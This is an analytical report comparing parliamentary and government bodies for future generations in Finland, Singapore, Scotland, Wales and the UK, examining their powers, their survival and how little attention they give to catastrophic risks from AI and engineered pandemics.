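The Finnish parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993. Its 17 members come from all the parties, in proportion to their seats. Other committees cover a single field, but this one deals directly with the Prime Minister, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*. The Committee for the Future (2011) argued that no other minister had broad enough responsibilities, and that the Prime Minister should also choose the theme of the government's reports on the future.

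Finland's government sends parliament a report on the future at least once each electoral term, and parliament's Committee for the Future drafts the reply. The committee also advises other committees and chooses its own research projects. EPTA, a network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments, describes it as the Finnish parliament's assessor of new technology and its effects on society. But Jones and colleagues note that the committee has little formal power over legislation and cannot act on complaints from the public.

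Even so, the Committee for the Future nearly failed to become permanent. Koskimaa and Raunio report in *Encouraging a longer time horizon* that in December 1999 the Constitutional Law Committee rejected permanent status by a single vote, before the full parliament approved it by 96 to 73. Martti Tiuri, who chaired the Committee for the Future from 1996 to 2003, recalled that members with a background in law had objected at first because they thought parliament should only make laws. Tiuri preferred to focus on technology and disagreed with the first chair, Eero Paloheimo, who wanted to concentrate on the environment.

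### One report and its reply

The government's 2025 report uses scenario planning. In this method, planners list the forces changing the world, pick out those that could go in very different directions, and combine the possible outcomes into a few consistent stories about the future. They then test present policy against each story.

The Finnish ministries listed 26 forces and 14 critical uncertainties, among them China, the global economy and technological disruption. They described four possible outcomes by 2045 for each uncertainty. From the more than 268 million combinations, they built four scenarios: a world of cooperation, one of technology giants, one of rival blocs and one that is breaking down. They added "wild cards", surprising events that could disrupt any scenario, such as an ice age in Europe or the loss of satellites to space debris. The committee's reply, *Valiokunnan mietintö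 TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), names only some of the wild cards, and none of those it names is an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control.

The planners then looked for measures that would help in every scenario, and chose sound public finances, security, and high levels of education and skills. This makes sense for a small country that cannot know which scenario will occur, but the method favours general resilience over preventing a particular catastrophe. Strict rules for virus laboratories, for example, help only in a scenario where a virus would otherwise have escaped.

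The committee heard nearly 60 experts, who thought the report was of high quality but complained that it gave no probabilities and did not separate likely developments from unlikely ones with enormous effects, which made it hard to set priorities. They also wanted the ministries to work out what the wild cards would mean for policy. These are serious gaps in planning for catastrophic risk. A finance minister needs probabilities to decide how much to spend, because an engineered pandemic with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in the next decade justifies far more spending than one with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

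Anna Kontula, the committee's chair, presented the reply to parliament on 27 May 2026. According to the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), she endorsed the request for probabilities and proposed reversing the order of the report's two parts. Officials would finish their analysis before an election, so that every party could use it, and the new government would follow with a short list of actions. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo agreed, and said such a paper would have been valuable when he led the last coalition talks. The committee also asked for a "generational responsibility act" requiring decision-makers to consider future generations systematically. Orpo was more cautious about this, calling it at least worth investigating.

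Parliament's earlier replies had similar results. A speaker recalled in the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 99/2025 rd* (2025) that parliament had demanded scenarios in 2019, and the 2025 report supplied them. The ministries also wrote that report jointly, as parliament had asked in response to the previous one. The committee has clearly changed how Finland studies the future, but there is less evidence that it has changed Finnish policy.

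Jones and colleagues say governments have tended to adopt the committee's responses. In the best example, which EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* records, a government programme incorporated almost all of the committee's report on the information society. The table also records that many ministers once sat on the committee. Jyrki Katainen, who chaired it from 2003 to 2007, became finance minister after that year's election and later prime minister. Some of the committee's influence therefore probably comes from former members who take its ideas into government.

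### What the committee says about AI and biotechnology

The committee made the threats and opportunities of AI one of seven themes for its hearings in spring 2026. Kontula said in her summary that AI could increase inequality, unsettle the labour market and enable hostile influence, and that preparing for it was urgent. She did not mention mass death or loss of control over AI. She described resolutions on preparing for AI alongside others on competitiveness, skills and sustainable growth. Eeva-Johanna Eloranta, another member, told parliament that technology policy was also security policy, but her questions were about who controls data and who owns algorithms.

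The committee's own technology studies are more adventurous. It began developing a method called the Radical Technology Inquirer in 2012, and used it in *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025). The latest edition, *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), uses generative AI to examine 100 technologies and their possible effects on 20 areas of life, such as transport, health care and power structures. The appendices run to over 2,000 pages and are meant mainly for AI systems to read.

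The study looks for technologies that could remove technical, economic or institutional constraints, and scores their maturity and their impact on each area. This is a good way to find powerful technologies early, but a high score does not show that a technology is dangerous. A tool for designing viruses, for example, might transform medicine and also make it easier to start an epidemic, and someone would have to assess the epidemic risk separately. The committee's list of English publications includes nothing devoted to genetic engineering since a 2020 report on its applications. From 2024 to 2026, the committee's main concerns were jobs, growth, inequality and political influence, and catastrophe came up mainly in connection with the environment.

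### Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

Singapore's Ministry of Defence began experimenting with scenario planning in the late 1980s. The government set up a Scenario Planning Office under the Prime Minister in 1995 and added the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 to study possible blind spots. Since 2015 the centre has belonged to the Strategy Group, which coordinates planning across ministries. The centre's *Who We Are* lists one official as director of both futures work and strategic planning. Brunswick Group's *What are the odds* reports that the centre has about a dozen staff.

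The centre's dozen staff can influence the rest of Singapore's government through the budget and through staff rotation. *Whole-of government integrated risk management in Singapore* (Ng, 2013), an official presentation, describes scenario planning as part of the annual planning and budget cycles. According to OECD OPSI, which studies innovation in government, officials work at the centre for a while and then take its methods to other departments.

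The centre's toolkit, "Scenario Planning Plus", keeps scenarios at its core but adds tools for sudden change. One aim is to detect weak signals, early and ambiguous signs of something that may become important. Another is to think about wild cards and "black swans", rare events with very large effects that few people expect. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Our Approach* lists six purposes:

1. Define the problem, using a framework that separates simple problems from complicated, complex and chaotic ones.
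2. Scan for change, partly by asking leading thinkers in many fields which issues are emerging.
3. Make sense of the results, for instance by ranking the forces at work by their likely impact.
4. Develop possible futures, through scenarios or "backcasting", which starts from a desired or feared future and works backwards to the policies that could lead there.
5. Design strategies, with war games among other tools.
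6. Monitor indicators that might give early warning of a threat.

Backcasting could be the most useful of these tools for technological catastrophe. An analyst could start with an engineered pandemic in 2035 and ask who made the virus, where they bought the DNA and who could have refused to sell it. The answers would suggest preventive measures even if nobody could estimate how likely the pandemic was. Weak signals are harder to use. They are easy to recognise after a disaster, but an analyst who collects them beforehand will also collect many that lead nowhere.

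Jones and colleagues think the toolkit is well suited to global catastrophic and existential risks, but the projects they cite concern automation and the workforce, renewable energy and national identity. Although the centre is free to study problems that do not yet seem urgent, these projects do not show that it has applied the toolkit to human extinction.

### Does it depend on one-party rule?

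Jones and colleagues doubt that Britain could easily copy the centre, because the People's Action Party has governed Singapore for more than half a century and a government that expects to stay in power can plan for decades. They also mention Singapore's small size, lack of natural resources and precarious location, which make its leaders feel insecure, and a culture that they think values collective prosperity more than individual freedom.

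These causes are hard to separate with only one such country to study. Foresight can survive changes of government, as Finland's committee has for more than three decades. But that committee belongs to parliament, where all parties have seats, whereas Singapore's centre belongs to the executive, and a new prime minister from another party might see it as the old government's think tank. Long rule by one party probably matters more to the centre's security and its place in the budget cycle than to its methods, which any civil service could learn.

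Long rule by one party also means that if the Singaporean government ignores a warning, another party is unlikely to take office and act on it. The centre depends on the people it would have to criticise. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these people could influence its agenda or close it, but think this unlikely. In Finland, opposition members help write the reply and can use it against the government at the next election.

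### Informing politicians or representing the unborn

The stated mission of Singapore's centre is to help the government deal with emerging challenges and opportunities. It does not claim to represent future people. If a policy benefited Singaporeans now but harmed those born in 2100, the centre could point this out, but it has no duty to side with the later generation.

Finland's committee comes closer to considering future generations. Kontula told parliament that it should ask what each scenario would mean for families, workers, generations not yet born and other species. Timo Harakka, the deputy chair, defined future generations as both today's young people and Finns not yet born. But the debate soon shifted towards today's young people. Harakka cited a survey in which the share of young people optimistic about their own future had fallen from 80 to 61 per cent, and Orpo spoke about the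 worries of his children, who are in their twenties.

The committee's request for a generational responsibility act suggests that its members do not think their work is enough. They can raise the interests of future generations, but nothing obliges ministers to weigh those interests when making decisions. In practice, both bodies mainly inform present politicians. That may be enough for a catastrophe that also threatens present voters, but it is less likely to be enough for one a century away.

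Both bodies have mandates that let them study technological risks, since Finland's committee must assess technology and Singapore's centre can study almost anything. Getting information would be harder. Finland's committee heard from ministries, research institutes and universities in 2025 and 2026, but its list of witnesses includes no major AI developer. Singapore's centre has colleagues throughout the government and can invite experts to talk, but that does not let it inspect their laboratories.

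Neither body can compel anyone to change a policy, though Finland's committee has an exchange with the government every term, and in 2026 the Prime Minister answered in person. Their countries also have limited influence abroad, and Kontula admitted that a small state has limited control over its future. This may explain why both bodies tend to treat the future as something to prepare for. Preparation makes sense for a small country facing a change in the climate or the world economy, but it would be little help against human extinction, which someone has to prevent.

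### How much their survival owes to weakness

Jones and colleagues attribute the Finnish committee's long life partly to its having enough power to matter but too little to provoke a serious challenge. The fate of the Israeli and Hungarian offices supports this. Yet 73 members of parliament voted against making the committee permanent in 1999, even though it had no power over bills then either. The committee also had broad support from the start, and Finland had an established society for futures studies. Its membership probably helps as well. In Israel, Yariv Levin complained that he could not argue with a commissioner as an equal, but Finnish politicians hear about the future from fellow politicians, and any party that dislikes the committee's conclusions has members there who can dispute them.

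Having little power does little by itself to protect a foresight body from being dissolved, as the case of Scotland's Futures Forum shows. The Scottish Parliament founded the forum in 2005, inspired by the Finnish committee, but set it up as a small company with a board of parliamentarians and outsiders. It holds seminars and publishes reports and blogs, and its events on AI have dealt with schools, creative work, deepfakes and democracy. The forum has no power that could threaten a minister, yet it has announced that the parliament's management body will dissolve the company and replace it with a futures service inside the parliament.

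The reasons were mostly practical. Researchers interviewed 28 people, including members of parliament, their staff and officials, for the Scottish Parliamentary Corporate Body's *Review of Scotland's Futures Forum* (2025). All the interviewees thought futures work was vital, but some complained about the bureaucracy of running a company, and they did not insist on keeping the forum in its current form. The new service may do the same work better, but it will still depend on the parliament for staff and money.

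Some people in Scotland now want something closer to the Finnish original, as a committee of senior MPs at Westminster did in 2024. In June 2026 Carnegie UK's *Development of a Scottish Parliament Committee for the Future* urged party leaders to create a committee that would check whether the government's policies and spending match its long-term aims. The parliament's finance committee had already backed the idea after visiting Lithuania, which has a similar committee. Regular scrutiny of spending would give Scottish members more influence than the forum ever had, though ministers would also have more reason to resent them.

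## Wales: the Future Generations Commissioner and artificial intelligence

Since 2015, Wales has had the kind of law that Finland's Committee for the Future now wants. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act legally requires Welsh public bodies to think about the long term, and it created a commissioner to help them do so. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, has begun to campaign on artificial intelligence, though so far he has focused mainly on its effects on public services, jobs and natural resources.

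### What the Act requires

The Act sets seven well-being goals: a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. Each public body sets its own well-being objectives, takes steps to meet them and reports on its progress. It must work towards all seven goals, including those far from its usual work.

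It must also follow five "ways of working", which the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future* (2026), a report by members of the Welsh Parliament, describes roughly as follows:

- Long-term: balance present needs against the need to safeguard later ones.
- Prevention: act to stop problems from occurring or getting worse.
- Integration: consider how each objective affects the seven goals and the objectives of other public bodies.
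- Collaboration: work with anyone who could help to meet the objectives.
- Involvement: bring in people with an interest in the goals, and make sure they reflect the diversity of the area.

These duties apply to 55 public bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). The list in Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* includes the Welsh ministers, local authorities, health boards, Public Health Wales and the national library. The main bodies in each area also meet as a Public Services Board, which assesses local well-being and writes a plan to improve it. The Auditor General for Wales examines how well public bodies apply the Act when they set their objectives and act on them.

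None of the seven goals mentions technology or catastrophe, and Jones and colleagues do not count the Welsh office as having a mandate for technological risks. That seems too strict, because the goals are broad enough to cover such risks. An engineered pandemic, for example, would plainly defeat the aim of a healthier Wales, so the commissioner could ask a health board about that risk without a new law.

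The commissioner's difficulty is that he lacks power over the bodies he advises. The First Minister appoints him to promote sustainable development, advise public bodies and monitor their progress. The post dates from 2016, and Walker is the second commissioner, after Sophie Howe. His team gave expert advice 492 times in 2025–26, according to the commissioner's *A Year of Impact, Powering Change*. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee that the office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000.

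Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, distinguishes three kinds of commissioner. A regulator, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, sets legal standards and checks that organisations meet them. A champion, such as the Children's Commissioner, protects the rights of a particular group, usually by relying on a declaration of rights. A promoter encourages and advises. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, which Walker calls the weakest kind. A champion for people not yet born would have no declaration of rights to enforce.

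### The section 20 review

Walker's strongest power is to conduct a formal investigation under section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. An investigation has four steps.

1. The commissioner chooses a public body to review. He has to ask how far it is safeguarding future generations' ability to meet their needs, by taking account of the long-term impact of what it does under its well-being duty.
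2. He examines the steps the body has taken or plans to take, and how far it is meeting its objectives. The body must take part and give him evidence.
3. He makes recommendations.
4. The body must respond to the recommendations, but it does not have to carry them out.

The commissioner has no formal power to check later what happened. Howe asked the Senedd committee for one, and for the power to apply to the courts when a body fails to comply with a review's requirements.

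Howe carried out two section 20 reviews, and Walker has begun a third. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reports that he announced it in July 2026 as Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy. He launched it at a school in south Wales in November. The review examines how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy, and how communities could benefit more from a rapid move to renewable energy.

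There is little evidence on whether these reviews work. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd committee that section 20 reviews were rare and used a lot of resources, and that it was unclear whether they had changed anything. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a public body act. Both could be right, because a successful threat leaves no review to assess. In Hungary, Sándor Fülöp also used his power to suspend decisions mainly as a threat, but a Welsh body that ignores the commissioner's threat risks only some extra work and a critical report.

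Money also limits the power. Howe described reviews as expensive and said commissioners depended on ministers to pay for them. The office used to build up reserves for the years in which it planned a review, but a change in accounting rules ended this. The Welsh Government is one of the bodies the commissioner may investigate, so it has some control over whether he can afford to investigate it. The Senedd committee called the situation unacceptable. Walker has still launched the energy review.

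### Ten years of encouragement

The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee collected evidence on the Act from May to December 2025. It received 59 written submissions, questioned both commissioners, and consulted nearly 350 members of the public. In its March 2026 report, the committee praised the Act as groundbreaking but found progress slow and mixed.

Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals, although public bodies were getting better at applying the Act. The Auditor General found in 2025 that the Act was influencing planning and daily decisions. But he also found public bodies that had given it little or no explicit thought, and concluded that it was not driving the "system-wide change that was intended". The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which organisations adopt the Act's language without changing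 what they do.

Nobody can say precisely how much the Act has achieved. Several witnesses, including Howe, pointed out that it is hard to prove a decision would not have been made without the Act. The Welsh Government began designing an evaluation only around the Act's tenth anniversary, and said it could not assume the next minister would want to go ahead with it.

The committee thought the neglect of prevention was the most pressing problem. Walker had asked ministers to ring-fence money for prevention and increase it over time. The government refused because it wanted public bodies to control their own budgets and thought prevention should influence all spending. The committee did not accept this argument. The dispute was about problems such as preventable illness, where a programme can show results within a few years. If public bodies with a legal duty to consider prevention still cut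 it when money is short, they are even less likely to pay for protection against a catastrophe that may never happen.

The liveliest argument in the inquiry was about enforcement. Critics complained of the Act's "lack of teeth". Wales Environment Link (a network of environmental groups) and others noted that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Campaigners had tried and failed to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible at the time, said that not giving people legally enforceable rights was an "intentional policy choice".

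The Act may have a little more legal force than its critics think. Caer Smyth, of Cardiff University, told the committee that some duties looked suitable for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. These include the duties to take account of the five ways of working and of ministers' guidance. But these duties are about procedure. A court might overturn a decision because a council had ignored the long term, but the council could then consider the long term and make the same decision.

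Defenders of the Act, including the Welsh NHS Confederation and an official from Public Health Wales, feared that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with mere compliance. Howe, Jane Davidson (a former minister who helped originate the Act) and the Auditor General also preferred to encourage a change of culture. The concern is reasonable, because a health board may be less frank with a commissioner who might later take it to court. But many of the defenders had helped to create the system or worked for organisations that would face the penalties. Members of the public who took part in the inquiry were more frustrated. They said that public bodies often ignored their views and that the Act had made little difference to their lives.

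Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, two academics, cited the fate of Israel's commission as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful. The Welsh office has already lasted longer than either that commission or Hungary's original ombudsman. But the comparison with Israel is less relevant to taking public bodies to court, because a Welsh commissioner who sued a health board would not delay any legislation, and a judge would decide the case.

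Walker's own figures offer some evidence that encouragement works. He reports that every Public Services Board now assesses the risks of climate change in its area, compared with half before he recommended it in 2025. This evidence is fairly convincing because the task is specific. He also reports a 38 per cent increase in the number of public bodies accredited for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate based on the cost of living, but that is only about five more than the 13 accredited in 2025.

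In Big Issue's *Wales' future generations commissioner warns we're not doing enough for people*, Walker nevertheless argues that his role needs more power to stand up to short-termism. But he told the Senedd committee that any new enforcement should preserve the Act's emphasis on innovation and shared responsibility.

The committee found opinion fairly evenly split. It asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner take legal action against decisions that contradict the Act's principles and goals. Howe's suggestion of going to court over a section 20 review is narrower and would probably be easier to apply. It is much easier for a judge to establish whether a public body has responded to a recommendation than whether a decision contradicts seven broad goals, since a new factory, for example, might make Wales more prosperous but less resilient.

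The committee also suggested that the Senedd, instead of the government, should appoint and fund the commissioner. This might strengthen the office more than the power to sue would, because a commissioner who depends on ministers for money has a reason to avoid offending them. The committee wanted the law changed by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor. Hutt had told the committee she saw no need for stronger enforcement, though she was open to changes in how the office pays for reviews. The Senedd election in May 2026 left these questions to a new government, and the committee urged it to complete a rapid review of the Act by June 2027.

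### A request for a commission on AI

The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales first discussed AI mainly as a threat to jobs. On an older web page, the Commissioner suggests that robots, AI and computers could eliminate about 35 per cent of UK jobs, and asks readers what this would mean for their children and grandchildren.

Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, found in his *Future Generations Report 2025* that the Welsh public sector was not ready to benefit from AI or manage its risks. One benefit he mentioned was climate models that predict extreme weather. The risks he described were discrimination against disabled people and ethnic minorities, loss of privacy, and carbon emissions from data centres. He also noted that the Welsh trade union congress was studying AI's effects on jobs.

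The Commissioner's most useful finding was that public bodies and Public Services Boards had not included AI in their well-being objectives. Under the Act, a body's objectives determine what it has to plan for and report on, and the Auditor General's examinations start from them. If the objectives omit AI, a hospital or council can introduce it without the long-term scrutiny the Act is supposed to provide.

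Walker asked the Welsh Government to set up a commission that would examine AI's impact on public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure, and give the country a clear direction on using AI responsibly. This was one of 50 recommendations in the report, 46 of them addressed to the government.

In its published answers, the Welsh Government marked the recommendation "not applicable", explaining that it already had a Strategic AI Advisory Group and had helped to write ethical guidelines on AI for public bodies. The label is odd because the recommendation clearly applied to the government, which seems to have meant that it was already doing enough. The government was willing to refuse Walker openly, since it rejected outright his proposal to ring-fence money for prevention.

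The government's answer was also incomplete because it did not explain who would examine workforce planning or digital infrastructure, though ethical guidelines for public bodies may cover much of what Walker wanted for public services. A promoter has no remedy for an incomplete reply. Even if Walker had made the same recommendation after a section 20 review, the government would only have had to respond to it.

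### The call to pause data centres

Walker returned to digital infrastructure in November 2026 and called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until the government had issued national guidance. Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that he welcomed responsible investment in AI but said Wales could not decide on major new centres without understanding their long-term consequences and involving local people.

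He was concerned mainly about energy, water, the climate and the people who live near data centres. He asked for guidance on how to apply the Act to the centres, and for published assessments of their effects on water, energy, land, wildlife and equality. He wanted the assessments to include the combined effect of all the centres on the climate, because a planning authority that considers one application at a time could easily miss it. He also wanted communities to have an early say, share in the economic benefits, and perhaps use the waste heat.

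In a poll he commissioned, 66 per cent of people in Wales were worried about the effect of AI data centres on natural resources, though only 29 per cent were very worried. The poll covered the centres' demands on water and energy, so it does not show how people would weigh these against jobs and investment, or whether they support a pause.

The Welsh Government replied that it was developing a planning policy for data centres and would publish the main principles by the end of the year. It said that existing planning and environmental rules already provided robust checks, and that data centres could bring investment and skilled work. It did not agree to a pause, so some centres could win approval before the policy is ready. Walker may still get most of the guidance he wants, though the government was already working on it.

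This is environmental protection applied to the buildings that AI needs. An engineer can estimate a data centre's demand for water and electricity before anyone builds it, and a planning authority can refuse permission or impose conditions. The people affected live nearby and can attend a meeting. The case resembles the Hungarian power plant at Tokaj in all these respects, and an office for future generations is well suited to it.

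None of Walker's conditions concerns what a data centre's computers would be used for, such as training a model that could help someone design a virus. A pause would do little about that danger, because a company could train the model in another country and people in Wales would face the same risk from it.

### Catastrophic risk and the limits of devolution

Neither Walker's 2025 findings and recommendation on AI nor his statement on data centres mentions mass death, loss of control over AI systems, or the use of AI to make weapons. The 2025 report's main conclusions cover climate and nature, poverty, health, food, culture, public services and trust in institutions, but not engineered pathogens. His staff may have considered such risks without making them a public priority. His 2026 annual report has a chapter called "AI & the Future" and lists AI beside food as a "critical focus", although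 his own short summary of the year does not mention it.

Pandemics are a more surprising omission, because Wales had just been through one. Witnesses told the Senedd committee that Covid-19, like Brexit and the rising cost of living, had distracted public bodies from their long-term goals. Walker likewise described the pandemic as an external factor beyond public services' control. Although public bodies could not have stopped the virus from emerging, preparing for the next pandemic is a long-term goal, and the Act's duty to consider prevention seems to require it.

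Some of this narrowness comes from the limits of Welsh power. Walker conceded in his statement on data centres that Wales "cannot determine the global direction of AI". The Act imposes duties on Welsh public bodies but does not bind the UK Government or the companies that develop AI, so the commissioner cannot make them take part in a section 20 review. He may advise anyone whose work could contribute to the well-being goals, which could include an AI company, but the company is free to decline the advice.

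Even within Wales, the Act places no duties on universities, though some choose to follow its principles. If a Welsh university planned to make a virus more contagious, the commissioner could not review the university. He could at most review whether the public body that oversees tertiary education and research had considered the long-term impact of its own decisions.

The Welsh Government also excludes inspectorates from the Act because, it says, they have no executive functions. Under the present criteria, a Welsh laboratory inspectorate would therefore have no duty to consider future generations. Walker has asked ministers to widen the criteria and has suggested adding Estyn, which inspects schools. Wider criteria could also cover a laboratory inspectorate, if the Senedd had the power to create one.

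Walker could still do more about catastrophic risk with the powers he has. He could use a section 20 review to ask Public Health Wales how it is preparing for a pandemic worse than Covid-19, including one started deliberately, and it would have to give him evidence. Or he could build on his success with climate risk by recommending that Public Services Boards assess severe pandemics in the same way. A recommendation would cost much less than a formal review, and the boards bring together the health boards, councils and fire services that would have to respond.

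The next Future Trends Report, due by May 2027, is also an opportunity to cover an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, with an estimate of how likely each is. Welsh ministers must publish this study of long-term change within 12 months of each Senedd election, and the 2021 edition already discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), his team contributes to the report through Hwb Dyfodol, a foresight network that now has more than 90 members. If the report covered these risks, Walker could cite an official document when he asked public bodies what they were doing about them. He has also called for a Senedd "committee for the future", according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'* (2026).

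Most of this would prepare Wales for a catastrophe that began elsewhere. To help prevent one, the commissioner would have to persuade governments and companies that have no duty to reply to him. He has some standing abroad because the Act has attracted interest from other countries and the United Nations. But he has built that reputation on sustainable development, and his office would need expert advice on AI and biology before its warnings about either were taken as seriously as its work in that field.

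## The UK Parliament: a cross-party group, a bill and calls for a committee

The UK Parliament holds many of the powers that Wales lacks and has never created a commissioner for future generations. Since 2017, campaigners at Westminster have pursued an informal group of parliamentarians, a bill based on the Welsh Act and a committee like Finland's. The group came directly out of the work of Jones and colleagues, who compared other countries' institutions to find out what would suit Britain.

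### Six institutions and a dilemma

Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan wrote their study while involved in student societies at Cambridge. They presented it at a 2016 conference on catastrophic risk, and the journal *Futures* published it in February 2018, according to Jones and colleagues' summary. The 2024 version is a book chapter with some later notes.

They studied one institution each from Finland, Hungary, Singapore, Israel, Scotland and Wales. They left out bodies such as environmental protection agencies, which help future generations only indirectly. For each institution, they examined its structure, functions, power and range of subjects, and the politics of the time. They then asked which features might work in England, which had no such institution.

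They judged success by three measures. The most important was whether the institution made present decisions take better account of later generations. They admitted this was vague, but a narrow definition would have excluded institutions that work in unusual ways. They also considered how long an institution lasted and whether it got politicians and the public talking about the subject.

Longevity is by far the easiest of these to measure, and their conclusions rely on it heavily. But an institution can last because it is useful or because it bothers nobody. They could count more than 100 events held by Scotland's Futures Forum in five years, but found it hard to say whether the events had affected policy.

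Their main finding is that politicians did not tolerate any institution strong enough to bring about the changes that future generations need. The Israeli and Hungarian commissioners had the most power, and politicians soon abolished one post and weakened the other. Jones and colleagues chose to recommend what was politically feasible, and conceded that it might not be nearly enough.

Six cases are very few for such a general claim. There are 15 pairs among six institutions, so even if power had nothing to do with survival, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that the two to fall were the two strongest. The Hungarian case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the government that demoted the commissioner was reorganising the courts and the public media as well. The Israeli case is better evidence, since members of the Knesset complained openly about the commissioner's authority.

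Britain's Sustainable Development Commission does not fit the pattern. It analysed government departments' plans for sustainable development and answered official consultations, often disagreeing with government policy. It had no power to stop anything, yet the government abolished it in 2010. Jones and colleagues discuss it only as background, because future generations were not its explicit subject. Adding it as a seventh case raises the probability that the two strongest would, by chance alone, be among the three abolished to 1 in 7. Scotland's forum was also weak, and counting its dissolution raises the probability to 2 in 7.

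The reasons for abolishing the British commission are unclear, though Jones and colleagues suspect that its criticism had annoyed ministers. It was easy to abolish because no statute protected its independence. Its abolition helped persuade politicians in Wales to put their own arrangements into law. But a law offers limited protection. Israel's law remained in force for years while the commissioner's post was vacant, and the UK Parliament can repeal any statute it has passed.

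So power probably does put an office at risk by giving politicians a reason to get rid of it, but they can also get rid of a weak office with little trouble. Jones and colleagues also found that institutions last longer with cross-party and public support, which may be the more useful finding. It fits Finland, where every party has members on the committee, and Hungary, where campaigners saved a deputy's post but not the commissioner's powers.

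### What the study recommended

Jones and colleagues advised against giving a new British institution substantive powers, at least at first. They made seven recommendations:

1. Parliamentarians should form an all-party parliamentary group on future generations.
2. A new law should require the explanatory notes to every government bill to describe the bill's long-term risks.
3. Research institutes and think tanks that study the future should form an expert panel to advise the government. It could become a public body at arm's length from ministers, like the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management.
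4. If Britain adopts a Bill of Rights, it should include the rights of future generations, because politicians find laws on rights hard to repeal.
5. In the longer term, Parliament should create a joint committee of MPs and peers to check every government bill against the interests of future generations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights already does this for human rights.
6. Any institution for future generations should have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology, as well as environmental sustainability.
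7. Civil society should build strong cross-party support for these measures.

They also rejected several ideas. They thought a third house of Parliament with randomly chosen members and a veto, which the philosopher Rupert Read proposed, would not last. An annual debate on future generations might make politicians complacent for the rest of the year. A Royal Commission usually reports on one issue within a few years and then closes, so it does not suit a permanent problem.

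The sixth recommendation matters most for technological catastrophe and would cost very little. Israel's commissioner had such a mandate but apparently never used it against a technological danger, so somebody in the office must also understand the technology and want to work on its risks.

### The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal, registered group of MPs and peers from several parties who share an interest in a subject. The groups must hold annual elections but have no formal powers or funding, and charities or companies often pay for the staff who run them. Jones and colleagues liked this option because it needed only ten interested parliamentarians and gave outside campaigners access to Parliament.

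Jones and another Cambridge student, Tildy Stokes, spent the summer of 2017 looking for members. They registered the group that October and launched it in January 2018. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, was its first chair, according to FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018). Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) provided the secretariat, the staff who organise a group's work. In an article about the launch, quoted by CSER, the founders promised to focus on "extreme technological risks".

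Most of the information about what the group did comes from Sam Hilton, a former civil servant who ran it from March 2019 until early 2021. He wrote a chapter about it in Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a collection of essays on philanthropy and the long-term future. He wrote the chapter to show what a small grant can achieve in politics, so it focuses on the group's successes.

Hilton and Stokes's team raised £28,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, two organisations that fund work on such risks. The money paid Hilton for four days a week and his colleague Caroline Baylon for one. Over the 13 months to April 2020, the group cost £38,000, ran eleven events and grew from 23 parliamentarians to 75. Few parliamentarians came to events at first because they were preoccupied with Brexit. After the December 2019 election, interest rose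 sharply, and more than fifty attended the group's annual meeting.

The staff looked briefly into AI, autonomous weapons, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, and advised civil servants working on AI policy. They worked more on an inquiry into how government could plan for the long term, which reflected the interests of the chair at the time, Bambos Charalambous.

Hilton's most important claim is that the group got the House of Lords to set up a select committee on risk assessment and risk management. The group asked for one, and the Lords agreed in April 2020. But Covid-19 had just shown everyone in Parliament why such a committee might be useful, and other people may well have asked for one too. Hilton also reports that the phrase "future generations" became about 2.5 times as common in parliamentary debates after the group was created. Some of that increase must come from debates on a bill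 with the phrase in its title, and some from growing concern about the climate.

There is little independent evidence about the cross-party group. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's account confirms the group's launch, and parliamentary records confirm the existence of the bill it supported, but neither shows that the group changed government policy.

In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review*, Sam Hilton followed up his earlier claims about the group's impact, looking at the situation in December 2025. He found noticeable improvements in how the government assesses risks and some in who is accountable for them, but described the changes as incremental. Plans for a Scottish commissioner, which he had earlier counted as a success, had made minimal progress. The inquiry into long-term policymaking never published a report.

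Hilton had expected the group's gains to fade without further work, and was surprised to find that other organisations had followed them up. This is good for the policies, but it also suggests that those organisations might have achieved some of the changes without the group. In hindsight, he thinks he would have done more good by campaigning for specific measures against specific risks.

The group ran short of money in 2021, so Hilton cut his hours, and Baylon took over the following year. She had a background in defence and foresight, and the group turned towards Ukraine, defence and scenario planning. Hilton thinks he should have warned funders more clearly that a change of staff could change the group's focus so much. In early 2024 Baylon left for the United States to care for her family. The group could not afford a replacement and lost its registration that March. It registered again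 and resumed its events in November 2025, and in December it held one with a foresight group from the Ukrainian parliament.

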